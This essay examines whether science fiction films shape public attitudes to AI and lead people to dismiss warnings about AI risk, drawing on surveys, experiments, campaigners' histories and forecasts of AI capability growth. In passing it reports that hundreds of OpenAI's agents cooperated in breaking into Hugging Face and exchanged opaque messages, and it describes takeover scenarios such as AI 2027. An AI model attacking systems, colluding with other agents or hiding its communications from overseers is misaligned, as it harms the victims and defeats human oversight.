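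The researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again in September and October 2020. Unlike a single survey, this can show whether viewers of science fiction changed their minds more than similar people who began with the same opinion. The results showed no clear difference. Viewing was measured on a four-point scale, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, and each step up was associated with a 0.02-point rise in support on a scale from 0 to 4. The standard error was 0.03, so the true figure could easily be zero.

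The result rules out a large effect over six months, but cultivation theory is about effects that build up over decades. Most adults in 2020 had already had years to absorb *The Terminator* and its sequels. If those films had shaped their opinions, the effect would already have been present in March, and the researchers would have removed it by comparing people who started from the same opinion.

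Brewer and colleagues did find that science fiction went with a change of mind among some viewers. Let N be how often someone follows technology news and T how often they talk about new technology, each scored from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). In their model, each step up in science fiction viewing then goes with a change in support of

s = 0.02 + 0.06N − 0.09T

For people who follow technology news nearly every day but hardly ever talk about technology, s is 0.20, so the most frequent viewers are 0.6 points more favourable to AI than the least frequent, who are three steps below them. For people who talk about technology nearly every day but hardly follow the news, s is −0.25, so the most frequent viewers are about 0.75 points less favourable. At the survey's averages for following the news (N = 1.60) and talking about technology (T = 1.15), s is about 0.01,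 which is why there was no effect overall.

The researchers suggest that news coverage, mostly positive at the time, made friendly film machines more appealing and hostile ones seem far-fetched. They also suggest that people prefer to talk about the frightening machines, so conversation spreads the fear. Both ideas are plausible, but the two extreme viewers in the example are probably rare, since people who follow technology closely tend to talk about it too. For someone who does both nearly every day, s is −0.07. The three interaction terms in the full model also added less than one percentage point to the share of variation it explained.

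An older study gives a similar first impression. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) asked 287 volunteers which films on a list they had seen and measured their attitudes to robots with an 11-item questionnaire. They describe the list as 12 films, half with friendly robots and half with hostile ones, but name only 11. The more of these films people had seen, the less negative they were about robots. The correlation was −0.28, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes.

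Riek and colleagues recruited 132 of the volunteers at a London showing of *Blade Runner*. The audience had bought tickets without knowing what the film would be, and came in costume. The other 155 volunteers answered online. The cinema crowd was very likely to include both film fans and people curious about robots, and the researchers acknowledge that an interest in technology may explain the result.

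Of the individual films, only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E* had a significant link with attitudes, and all three have friendly robots. The links were very small, and with a dozen films tested, one or two could be due to chance. No film with hostile AI, including *The Terminator* and *2001*, had a significant link in either direction.

### Believing what is on the screen

How much people watch may matter less than whether they find it believable. Nader and colleagues asked their respondents whether entertainment media represent AI realistically. Of the 630 who took a side, 455 said yes and 175 said no. The researchers report how the two groups differed as odds ratios, which can make gaps sound larger than they are. Their counts give these percentages:

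| Belief | Find screen AI realistic | Find it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| They could have an affectionate relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| They are optimistic about AI's future | 83% | 64% |

The percentages for relationships and optimism leave out people who gave a neutral answer.

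People who find screen AI realistic differ most from those who don't in whether they imagine an affectionate relationship with an AI. Nader and colleagues describe the first group as "nearly 4 times more likely" to do so, but that figure compares odds. In percentages, they are a little under three times as likely, which is still a large gap. People rarely discuss stories about such relationships, like *Her*, as a danger.

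The evidence for a difference over a takeover is much weaker. A standard chi-squared test on these two groups alone gives a p-value of about 0.19, so a gap this size could easily arise by chance. The researchers report 0.005, perhaps because their test also included people who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI on screen is realistic.

Nader and colleagues suggest that people learn from portrayals of AI they find accurate and disregard those they find absurd. In their survey, only 35% of respondents called the AI in the *Terminator* films realistic, compared with 57% for *Black Mirror*, a television series about the unwelcome effects of technology, and 54% for *Her*. But people's existing beliefs about AI could equally determine which portrayals they find realistic. Someone who already thinks he could love a machine may find *Her* realistic for that reason, and a single survey cannot show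 whether the belief came before the film.

People who found screen AI realistic were far more optimistic about AI and, if anything, slightly more likely to think it could take over the world. Support for AI and belief in its dangers can therefore go together. Most studies of science fiction have measured only liking or support, so they cannot show whether films make danger seem more or less likely.

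Before the survey, the researchers held small discussions with university students and staff, who watched clips from *Terminator 2* and other films. Only one participant thought a doomsday was realistic. That person thought the likelier danger was not Skynet but an AI "that is very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way", which destroys the world by accident while trying to improve some product. This is close to the researchers' worry about badly specified goals.

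### What happens when researchers choose the film

An experiment avoids the main weakness of these surveys. Researchers decide at random who watches what, so enthusiasts cannot all choose the same group, and a later difference between the groups is probably due to the film or to chance.

Appel and colleagues did this with 56 students, most of them women in their early twenties. They showed 29 of them *Robot and Frank*, a 2012 film in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another science fiction film from 2012 with the same audience rating and no robots. Everyone answered questions about service robots for the elderly after the film, and again online about two weeks later.

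Students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what such robots could do. The difference was 1.00 point on a five-point scale, and 0.97 points two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use such a robot, scoring 0.16 points higher straight after the film and 0.12 higher after two weeks. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the true effect could have been anything from a drop of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

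Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the film led to greater acceptance, because they found an indirect path. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each point of clarity went with 0.38 points more of a feeling that service robots fitted the student's own life and principles, and each point of that feeling went with 0.79 points more willingness. Multiplying the three gives

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30

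The random choice of film tested only the first of these links. The other two are correlations, which could arise because a student who likes the idea of a robot carer says both that it suits her principles and that she would use one. The overall effect is smaller than 0.30, so other routes in the model must have reduced willingness. The researchers suspect that a clear idea of a new technology can put some people off.

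The experiment is also weak evidence against narrative transportation as an explanation. The students found both films equally absorbing, and those who felt most absorbed did not react differently from the rest. But the sample was so small that the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

*Robot and Frank* is a gentle film, and Appel and colleagues accept that one about dangerous technology might have had a more negative effect. The nearest test of menacing AI, a 2021 experiment that Brewer and colleagues describe, used text and pictures. People read about AI as either a tool of progress or a force beyond control, and saw pictures of either friendly robots or film villains such as Skynet. Support for AI was highest when the hopeful text came with friendly robots and lowest when the worrying text came with villains. This suggests that menacing images reduce support for AI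 most when they illustrate a menacing argument. The experiment does not show how watching a whole film would affect people, or how long the effect lasts.

The clearest sign of fear comes from research on weapons. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young summarise a survey experiment on autonomous weapons with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots", as campaigners for a ban do, made people more hostile to them. They also asked everyone which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about weapons, and so had killer robots fresh in their minds, while the other half answered it afterwards.

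Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect overall. But people who had seen many science fiction films were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people. Their opposition was stronger when the film questions came first, but only among the most devoted fans.

The reminder is the best available test of the availability heuristic because the researchers assigned it at random. If remembered films drove public fear of these weapons, a reminder should have raised opposition across the whole sample, since nearly everyone knows the Terminator. It apparently did so only among fans, who may have had more examples to recall. This result calls for caution because researchers who find no overall effect and then look at smaller groups are more likely to find one by chance. Carpenter and Young add that few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their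 own words. Most gave moral or tactical reasons why humans should make decisions to kill.

Fiction can change political attitudes in other areas. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on dystopian stories, the genre of *The Hunger Games*. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. They did not reduce people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it, although critics of the genre usually expect them to. The experiments were not about AI, but they are a good reason not to guess a story's effect from how gloomy it is.

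### Why would frightening films have friendly fans?

Self-selection is the best-supported explanation. People who enjoy technology choose to watch films about it, and they would probably favour AI development even without such films. This would explain the costumed crowd at *Blade Runner*, why the 12-point gap was no longer significant after Brewer's group adjusted for other differences, and why there was no change over six months. But the adjustment could also have hidden a real effect. If science fiction leads people to follow technology news, and the news makes them like AI, then comparing people who follow equal amounts of news removes part of the films' effect.

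Stories may also make a technology easier to imagine. People are often uneasy about things they can't picture, and a film shows them what a machine might be like to live with. The students who watched *Robot and Frank* had clearer ideas, which is good evidence for part of this. In another experiment that Appel and colleagues describe, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it did. But neither result shows that a film makes people support a technology, and being able to picture an autonomous weapon may be a reason to oppose it.

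A frightening film may also make its technology appealing. Skynet is terrifying because it is brilliant, and a viewer may come away impressed. David Kirby, who studies science in cinema, argues that inventions in films work as prototypes, showing the public that a technology could exist and be useful. His examples include *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 horror film that helped create enthusiasm for virtual reality.

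An online survey of 1,015 US adults in February 2024 gives some support for this. The questions covered mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and terraforming (making another planet habitable). Frequent science fiction viewers were more in favour of both, after allowing for age, gender, politics, education and how closely they followed science news. The difference was larger for mind uploading, although *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds as slaves and as victims of endless electrocution. Yet frequent viewers were not significantly more likely overall to think that anyone would develop mind uploading.

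The same survey asked viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt in science fiction. Viewers who felt more immersed thought both technologies were more likely, and they were more supportive of terraforming but not of mind uploading. This result fits narrative transportation better than the students' reactions to *Robot and Frank* do. But it comes from a single survey, and people who already believe in a technology may become immersed more easily in stories about it.

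Other findings fit less well with the idea that frightening portrayals make AI more appealing. In the study by Riek and colleagues, only films with friendly robots were linked to warmer attitudes, and the most devoted fans in Carpenter and Young's experiment were unusually hostile to autonomous weapons. A simpler reading is that enthusiasts like technology in general but dislike the particular machines they have learned to fear from films. Films could then influence their audience without making it hostile to AI as a whole.

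Fiction can also affect politics without changing the average person's mind. The New York police acquired robot dogs from Boston Dynamics in 2020. Nader and colleagues recount that the robots reminded many residents of "Metalhead", a *Black Mirror* episode in which very similar machines hunt people. City council members mentioned the resemblance when they condemned the robots, and the contract ended in April 2021. Nobody can say how much the episode contributed to that decision, but it gave opponents a familiar image, and a national survey of attitudes to AI would probably not have detected this.

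### The age of the evidence

Of these studies, only the survey of February 2024 has data from after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that survey was not about AI. Riek's volunteers answered in 2010, the students watched *Robot and Frank* around 2014, Carpenter and Young published their experiment in 2018, and the surveys by Nader's and Brewer's groups date from 2020.

Cultivation should be strongest where people have little experience of their own, as Banks notes about robots. In 2020, someone asked to imagine a talking machine had mainly films and voice assistants to draw on. Many people have since used a chatbot, and the Hugging Face break-in has given them an example from the news of AI out of control. Fiction may therefore have less influence than it did. But many Americans still reported no experience of AI at the end of 2024, and an incident that resembles a film may make the film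 seem more believable.

Decades of films about hostile machines might help explain why so many American liberals and conservatives were already worried in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, but they cannot easily explain how opinion has changed since. Liberals have become more worried and conservatives have not, though both grew up with most of the same films. The share of film AIs that are villains also seems to have barely changed in decades.

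## Does the memory of science fiction make real warnings easier to dismiss?

Critics have dismissed warnings about AI as science fiction for more than a decade, but it is much less clear that they do so because they remember films. Most of these critics also have other reasons for doubt, which they would probably still have if they had never seen *The Terminator*. The best-documented harm is that disarmament groups put off campaigning against autonomous weapons, partly because they feared their warnings would sound like a film. Films can also help people give a warning, since a single title brings a whole scenario to mind.

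### From resemblance to dismissal

The argument is that people dismiss real warnings because they resemble science fiction. When a researcher warns that an AI system might escape its makers' control, the listener thinks of *The Terminator*, knows that the film is fiction, and assumes that what the researcher describes won't happen either.

The last step doesn't follow. Screenwriters also make up floods, murders and epidemics, and all of these happen. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows what it would take for a film to count as evidence. Let H be the claim that AI will one day escape human control, and F the existence of a famous film in which it does. Then

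odds of H, given F = odds of H × P(F | H) / P(F | not H)

The fraction compares how likely a film about rebellious machines would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Studios make these films because people buy tickets, which they would do in either case. The fraction is therefore close to 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Someone who gave a takeover a 5% or 50% chance before seeing the film should give it the same chance afterwards.

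A better argument for dismissing warnings is that science fiction may have biased the people who give them. Suppose a researcher has a 90% chance of warning about a danger if it is real and a 10% chance if it is not. Her warning then multiplies the odds that the danger is real by nine. If the robot films she watched as a child raised her chance of giving a false warning to 60%, her warning multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

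The article *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* argues along these lines, describing the "doomsters" as an outgrowth of techno-optimism, a movement whose main intellectual foundation it finds in postwar science fiction, "mostly filtered through movies, TV shows, and comic books". If that is right, it is a good reason not to take the doomsters' word for anything. But anyone can examine their arguments and test results without trusting them, and OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, regardless of how science fiction influenced the people who built them.

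### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on extinction risk from AI, has long complained about comparisons with films. He coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*. In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he writes that when he brings up advanced AI, the first response mentions *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time.

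His main objection is that a story cannot be a forecast, because a novelist has to choose one outcome while a forecaster can spread probability over many. In his parody of a probabilistic story, the hero boards an alien spacecraft and is carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Novelists also choose what is fun to read. He quotes Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with no other civilisation to replace it.

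Yudkowsky uses bits to measure the evidence that the storyteller skips. One bit halves the number of possibilities, so picking out a single scenario from 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits. Someone who has 98 has narrowed the field to four, and the rest is easy. A person who opens the discussion by asking whether AI will keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped nearly all of that narrowing. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, but the point holds for any large number of possible futures.

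In the essay, Yudkowsky is just as critical of people who believe the warning. He imagines someone objecting to a plan for very intelligent AI because it led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, and compares this to objecting that it led to nuclear war on Alpha Centauri. Such people treat the film as a case from history, not as a prophecy. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack in the second film. Yudkowsky admits to making the same mistake in an argument about a novel by Vernor Vinge. He protested that one character seemed weak only after losing most of his hardware, and then remembered that the character did not exist.

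People who believe warnings about AI still cite films as evidence. In September 2026, the radio presenter Scott Detrow discussed AI-controlled drones in the war in Ukraine on NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*. "Friends, we saw the movie", he said, using the film as evidence that an AI with too much power will seize control and come to kill you. He was half joking, and he added that he did not think AI was anywhere close to seizing nuclear missiles.

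A film can also skew a discussion among people who believe none of it, by influencing which questions they ask. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy. An article in National Geographic asks whether today's chatbots are a stepping stone towards Data from *Star Trek*, C-3PO or "more ominously, the Terminator". A reader who decides that chatbots will lead to none of these may think she has settled whether AI is dangerous.

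The second way of dismissing warnings is subtler. The listener accepts that AI could be dangerous in principle, but she expects the danger to look like the film and relaxes because nothing around her does. Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent who took part in the NPR discussion, said he did not know "that we're headed for 'The Terminator' scenario just yet". He was surely right, but that doesn't rule out a quite different disaster, even one only a year away.

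Yudkowsky offers reasoning and anecdotes, but does not measure how often any of this happens. He relies on experiments in which a glimpse of a single word strongly influenced people's judgments, and asks how much more a two-hour film must distort them. Other psychologists have since failed to repeat several of the best-known experiments of that kind.

### Critics who call it science fiction

*Malevolent superintelligence?*, an opinion piece apparently from the late 2010s in the London business newspaper City AM, attacks Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and flatly dismisses the idea of AI rebelling against us as "just science fiction". It compares his paperclip example to "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a 1797 poem in which an enchanted broom will not stop fetching water.

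The writer's other reasons are that AI companies exaggerate and that AI at the time was superhuman only in narrow ways, as an eagle is in its eyesight. The writer also objects that Bostrom assumes a single machine would prevail, although several might learn to cooperate. The writer does take one danger seriously, that AI will make weapons cheaper and deadlier.

The point about narrow abilities was fair when the article appeared, but it is much weaker now that one model can write software, prove theorems and plan a break-in. The hope that machines will cooperate is not reassuring either, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in attacking Hugging Face. City AM's writer also observes that created beings in myths and religions tend to worship their creators. This too is fictional evidence, used to reassure, and it leaves out *Frankenstein*. In the poem, the broom does exactly what the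 apprentice told it to do and nearly drowns him. The story does resemble Bostrom's example, but that shows only that people understood the problem of badly specified goals in 1797.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026) places the fear of AI in a long line of predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. It notes that far more of these apocalypses have been predicted than have happened so far, but grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which should be considered separately.

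A long record of false alarms is a reason to be wary of people who raise alarms. But a record of extinction predictions can contain only wrong ones, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Predictions of smaller disasters are a better test, and some of those came true.

In September, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in response to several Anthropic employees, who had said online the day before that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He means "fairy tale" as a technical judgment, since the first of his three points is that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to build superintelligent AI. He also thinks that their attempts to build it can do damage.

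In another essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport explains how he thinks intelligent people came to believe the tale. For years, members of the "rationalist" communities, which formed partly around Yudkowsky's writing, had discussed what would happen if a rogue AI existed. After ChatGPT appeared, many of them began to assume that one would exist. Newport thinks they had spent so long on the hypothetical that they couldn't help seeing ChatGPT as proof that they were right.

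Newport comes close to accusing Yudkowsky's admirers of a fallacy Yudkowsky himself described, in which a story becomes so familiar that it starts to feel like a fact. That may well be true of some of them. But people also move from "if" to "when" because the evidence has improved. Newport's account of the admirers' psychology cannot show which happened, and the underlying disagreement is about what the companies can build.

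All of these critics would still have an argument if they deleted every reference to stories. Their articles therefore show that "science fiction" is a handy label for claims people already doubt. Showing that films cause the doubt would require an experiment that varies what people take to be fiction and measures what they then believe.

### The same robots, as fact and as fiction

The closest experiment comes from a psychology thesis at the University of Sheffield. Naneva (2021), in *Attitudes toward robots*, showed people a six-minute video of three robots that shop, carry things and keep elderly people company. The robots were real and came from a European research project. At random, she told some participants that the video came from a documentary for a robotics conference, and told the rest that it came from a short science fiction film with remote-controlled props. Everyone then answered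 questions about the robots, most of them on five-point scales:

| Average answer, from 1 to 5 | Told it was fiction | Told it was real | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robots' abilities are those of current technology | 2.89 | 3.94 | Yes |
| It would be good to use these robots | 3.24 | 3.79 | Yes |
| I would enjoy being with them | 3.35 | 3.72 | No |
| I would feel anxious around them | 2.77 | 2.61 | No |
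| Real robots could do such things | 3.68 | 3.99 | No |

"Clear" here means that the difference was still statistically significant after Naneva adjusted for multiple comparisons. People in the fiction group rated using the robots a little over half a point lower, and were also more negative about dealing with robots in general. A reaction-time test of automatic associations showed no difference.

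This may not mean that a fictional label makes people take a machine less seriously. If people assumed that what fiction shows doesn't happen, the fiction group should have found the robots much less plausible, but the last row of the table shows that they found them only slightly less so. In a pilot study with 220 people, the two groups' plausibility ratings did not differ significantly either. Naneva points out that this makes sense because a made-up story can show something possible, and her participants seem to have understood that.

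The experiment also has serious weaknesses. Naneva excluded 94 of the 230 participants, mostly because they had spent less than 18 seconds on the page with the crucial description, a cut-off she chose after seeing the data. That left 136, fewer than half the number she had calculated she needed. Only six in ten of them took the robots to be what she had said they were, when guessing would have produced five in ten. No group watched the video without a label, so nobody can tell whether the fiction label lowered people's opinion or the documentary label raised it. A second experiment, using pictures of either famous film robots or real ones, found the reverse pattern, with a difference in automatic associations but none in stated opinions.

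The results apply only partly to warnings about AI. The video advertised helpful machines rather than warning of a danger, and liking a robot differs from believing in a danger. The fiction group was also, if anything, slightly more anxious. Most importantly, Naneva told people outright that they were watching fiction. Someone who hears a warning about AI hears a real person speaking in earnest, and the experiment did not test whether she would infer on her own that the warning is invented because it resembles a film.

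### Campaigners who feared the comparison

The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied campaigners against autonomous weapons, whose warning sounded like a film from the start. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners and attended their main events. She had described part of the story in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014).

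By Carpenter's account, scientists began warning about such weapons around 2007, when reporters covering the weapons were already referring to *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica*. A network of scientists and philosophers, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, later asked established disarmament groups for help. The groups refused because the hype made them worry that people would regard the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. They did not launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots until April 2013.

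The campaigners' critics then did roughly what the campaigners had feared. A contributor to Forbes accused the campaign against autonomous weapons of scaremongering. When governments met in Geneva in May 2014 to discuss the weapons, no campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* in the sessions, but their opponents did. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who favours developing them, said that the campaign relied on "pathos" and "hype".

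The campaigners had decided to address the comparison directly. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of disarmament work, explained the choice of name by quoting a character's advice in *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". In its first press release, the campaign said that it was not talking about the Terminator. Its mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Campaigners dropped the phrase "killer robots" when speaking to diplomats and military lawyers, and talked about "meaningful human control" instead.

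A reader of Carpenter's post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva thought the campaign's film-like name might make the issue hard to take seriously, because opponents could use the image to belittle it. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both this possibility and the opposite one, that the name frightens people. In her survey experiment on these weapons, the phrase "killer robots" made almost no difference to how people felt, and the campaign's name did not measurably affect support for the campaign. About 500 people read each wording, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points for the difference between them, so the name could have had a small effect in either direction.

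The fear of ridicule therefore seems partly misplaced. It mattered a great deal to the organisations that decide which warnings the public hears, but apparently little to the public. This conclusion is tentative because the campaigners were explaining their own past decisions, Carpenter writes as their defender, and disarmament groups turn down many causes for lack of money or time. Autonomous weapons are also an easier case than extinction, because everybody understands that a weapon can kill. To accept a warning of extinction, people have to believe in abilities that no machine yet has, so the science fiction label may do more damage there.

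### One title instead of an explanation

According to Qubit's *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, anyone who says AI might take control or wipe out humanity hardly needs to explain what they mean. Many people immediately picture *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or an episode of *Black Mirror*.

The article draws on 60 interviews with Hungarian university students, half from 2021 and 2022 and half from 2024 and 2025. The students described bad futures easily and in detail, and many brought up films unprompted. Even those who did not care for science fiction knew the plots from memes and conversation. They used films to help them think of dangers, but mostly did not believe that events would follow a film. They found good futures much harder to describe, and tended to describe the present with better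 healthcare and less housework.

These students neither dismissed the danger because it was in a film nor believed in it for that reason. Sixty students in one country are a small basis for a general claim, but a questionnaire with boxes for "likely" and "unlikely" would have missed this attitude. By the second round of interviews, many of the students were using ChatGPT or similar systems, so they could draw on their own experience as well as on films and the news.

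NPR also used films this way in September 2026, in a segment on what films about killer AI could tell listeners about that month's warnings, including one from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. Brumfiel chose *2001* and *Ex Machina* because in both, the makers mean well but get something they did not intend. He thought this was the source of much of the current anxiety. The strange messages that OpenAI's agents had sent each other during the break-in reminded him of the end of *Ex Machina*, which shows that nobody knew what the robot had been thinking.

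Brumfiel used the film well, picking the feature it shares with the event and then describing the event. NPR also played the lines from *Terminator 2* in which Skynet resists being switched off, so a listener who remembered only the skeletons would have learned something. Despite comparisons like these, most Americans told pollsters that month that they took the danger seriously.

### Films said to have moved presidents and voters

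Several films have a reputation for influencing policy, which suggests that remembering a film doesn't always lead people to dismiss a warning. The best known is *WarGames*, which Ronald Reagan watched at Camp David in June 1983, according to Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, *Dark Territory* (2016). A few days later, Reagan described the plot to a roomful of officials and members of Congress and asked the country's top general whether someone could break into sensitive military computers. The general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

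The order of events and the president's question make this a better case than most. But 15 months passed between the film and the directive, and government specialists had worried about the problem since the 1960s. One of them, the engineer Willis Ware, had advised the screenwriters, so *WarGames* is an exception to the rule that a film is no evidence. Reagan also noticed that a danger came from a film and asked an expert whether it was real, contrary to the argument about dismissal. The danger he took from the film was the teenager with a modem, and the directive didn't cover computers that launch missiles by themselves.

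The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden's AI policy is weaker. When he signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David. If the president hadn't already been worried about AI, Reed said, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Biden may therefore have been worried before he saw it. The film came out in July 2023, the month in which leading AI companies gave the White House voluntary safety commitments, so the policy was already well under way. Aides had also shown Biden fake images of himself and demonstrated how software can clone a voice. Nothing in Reed's account shows that the order would have been different without the film.

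About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, on 20 November 1983. Reagan saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In the same entry he concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. Researchers who surveyed the public before and after the broadcast found little change in opinions about nuclear weapons, although some found that viewers thought about nuclear war more. The film may have had less effect because the secretary of state appeared on the same channel straight afterwards to defend the government's position.

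Studies of *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which climate change freezes New York within days, offer more evidence on whether fiction makes warnings easier to dismiss. In the United States, Anthony Leiserowitz found that people who had seen the film were more worried about climate change than those who had not, though people who were already worried may have been more likely to see it. Only about one adult in ten had seen it in the cinema, so it could hardly have shifted national opinion. In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues compared cinemagoers' answers before and after the film. Afterwards, people were more concerned about climate change, and many said they wanted to act. But they also thought climate change was less likely to cause extreme events, and they had trouble telling the science from the drama.

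This study comes closest to measuring the effect that the argument about dismissal predicts. A film about a real danger made its audience more anxious but also more doubtful about the kind of disaster it showed. Perhaps the instant ice age was so absurd that it made more ordinary floods and storms less believable too. The study looked at people who had just left the cinema, and climate change is supported by decades of measurements, which extinction from AI is not. Still, it shows that concern and belief can move in opposite directions, so a study that measures only worry could miss a film's effect on what people believe.

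### *AI 2027* and other warnings in story form

Some researchers now write stories instead of avoiding them. In April 2025, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published *AI 2027*. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) describes it as a long, detailed scenario of how AI models could become all-powerful by 2027 and then wipe out humanity. The scenario follows a fictional company month by month as its AI agents take over the work of building their successors. It has two endings, one in which the company races on and everyone dies, and another in which it slows down in time.

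Yudkowsky's 2007 essay explains why a vivid scenario can persuade people more than it should. A scenario has to follow a single path through the future, and every added detail makes it less likely to come true. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Yet readers often feel that added detail makes a scenario more likely. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, people rated a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause.

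Readers may dismiss a dated scenario such as *AI 2027* too quickly if they treat one missed date as a refutation of the whole argument. But the dates also give critics something specific to dispute, which a general warning about loss of control does not. And *AI 2027*, unlike a film, was an attempt to get the future right.

The usual evidence that *AI 2027* persuades people is that important people have read it. Vice-President JD Vance, for example, said in May 2025 that he had. This is the same kind of evidence as the story about Biden and *Mission: Impossible*, and it doesn't show what Vance believed beforehand. Ticket sales and reviews also don't show whether documentaries such as *The AI Doc* (2026) change viewers' minds. To find out, researchers would have to randomly give some people the scenario and others the same argument without the story, then ask both groups some weeks later how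 likely they think each step is. The second group matters because *AI 2027* contains a great deal of argument, which might convince a reader on its own.

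## Why can progress be visible and danger still feel far away?

People tend to misjudge growth, think vaguely about distant events and stay calm when others look calm. Even without films, these habits could make danger from AI feel remote to someone who has watched chatbots improve every year. But researchers have rarely tested them on AI, and in the main experiment on distance, the most distant date caused the most worry. People also have ordinary reasons for doubt, including decades of failed predictions, disagreement among experts and AI companies' interest in publicity.

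### Underestimating growth

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published an experiment on exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. They showed people a made-up pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1970 to 1974, and asked for an intuitive estimate for 1979. The index grew about 2.7-fold a year, so the answer was roughly 22,000, but nine in ten people guessed less than half of that.

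Their guesses followed a pattern. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people do extend such a series by a constant factor, but the factor is much too small. If the true yearly factor is e^b, people behave as though it were

αe^(βb)

where α is about 1 and β is typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, b is 1. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 would therefore expect growth of 22% a year and guess about 400 for 1979.

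Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people judge exponential growth considerably better when it is presented as a falling series. Even then, only about a quarter got the numerical problems right.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers keep citing it uncritically. But he does not conclude that people are good at estimating exponential growth, and studies from the coronavirus pandemic found the same bias with real data. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, people in March 2020 estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the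 growth by 45.7% on average. People who had the mistake corrected became more willing to support social distancing.

METR's time horizons allow the same exercise for AI. The 50% horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released 164 days later. Suppose someone had used these two figures to forecast the horizon on 5 February 2026, another 182 days on, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. A straight line gives

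214 + (214 − 60) × 182/164 ≈ 385 minutes, or 6.4 hours

and steady doubling gives

214 × (214/60)^(182/164) ≈ 878 minutes, or 14.6 hours.

METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is closer to the forecast based on steady doubling. METR revised its method in between, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The confidence interval also runs from about 5 to 66 hours and includes both forecasts, so we can't tell from this one result which way of forecasting was right.

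The choice matters much more over a longer period. A year later, in February 2027, the straight line would reach 12 hours, while steady doubling would reach about 248 hours, or six working weeks. Someone who thinks in straight lines would see AI gaining about half an hour a month, so she would notice the progress but have no reason to expect anything dramatic soon.

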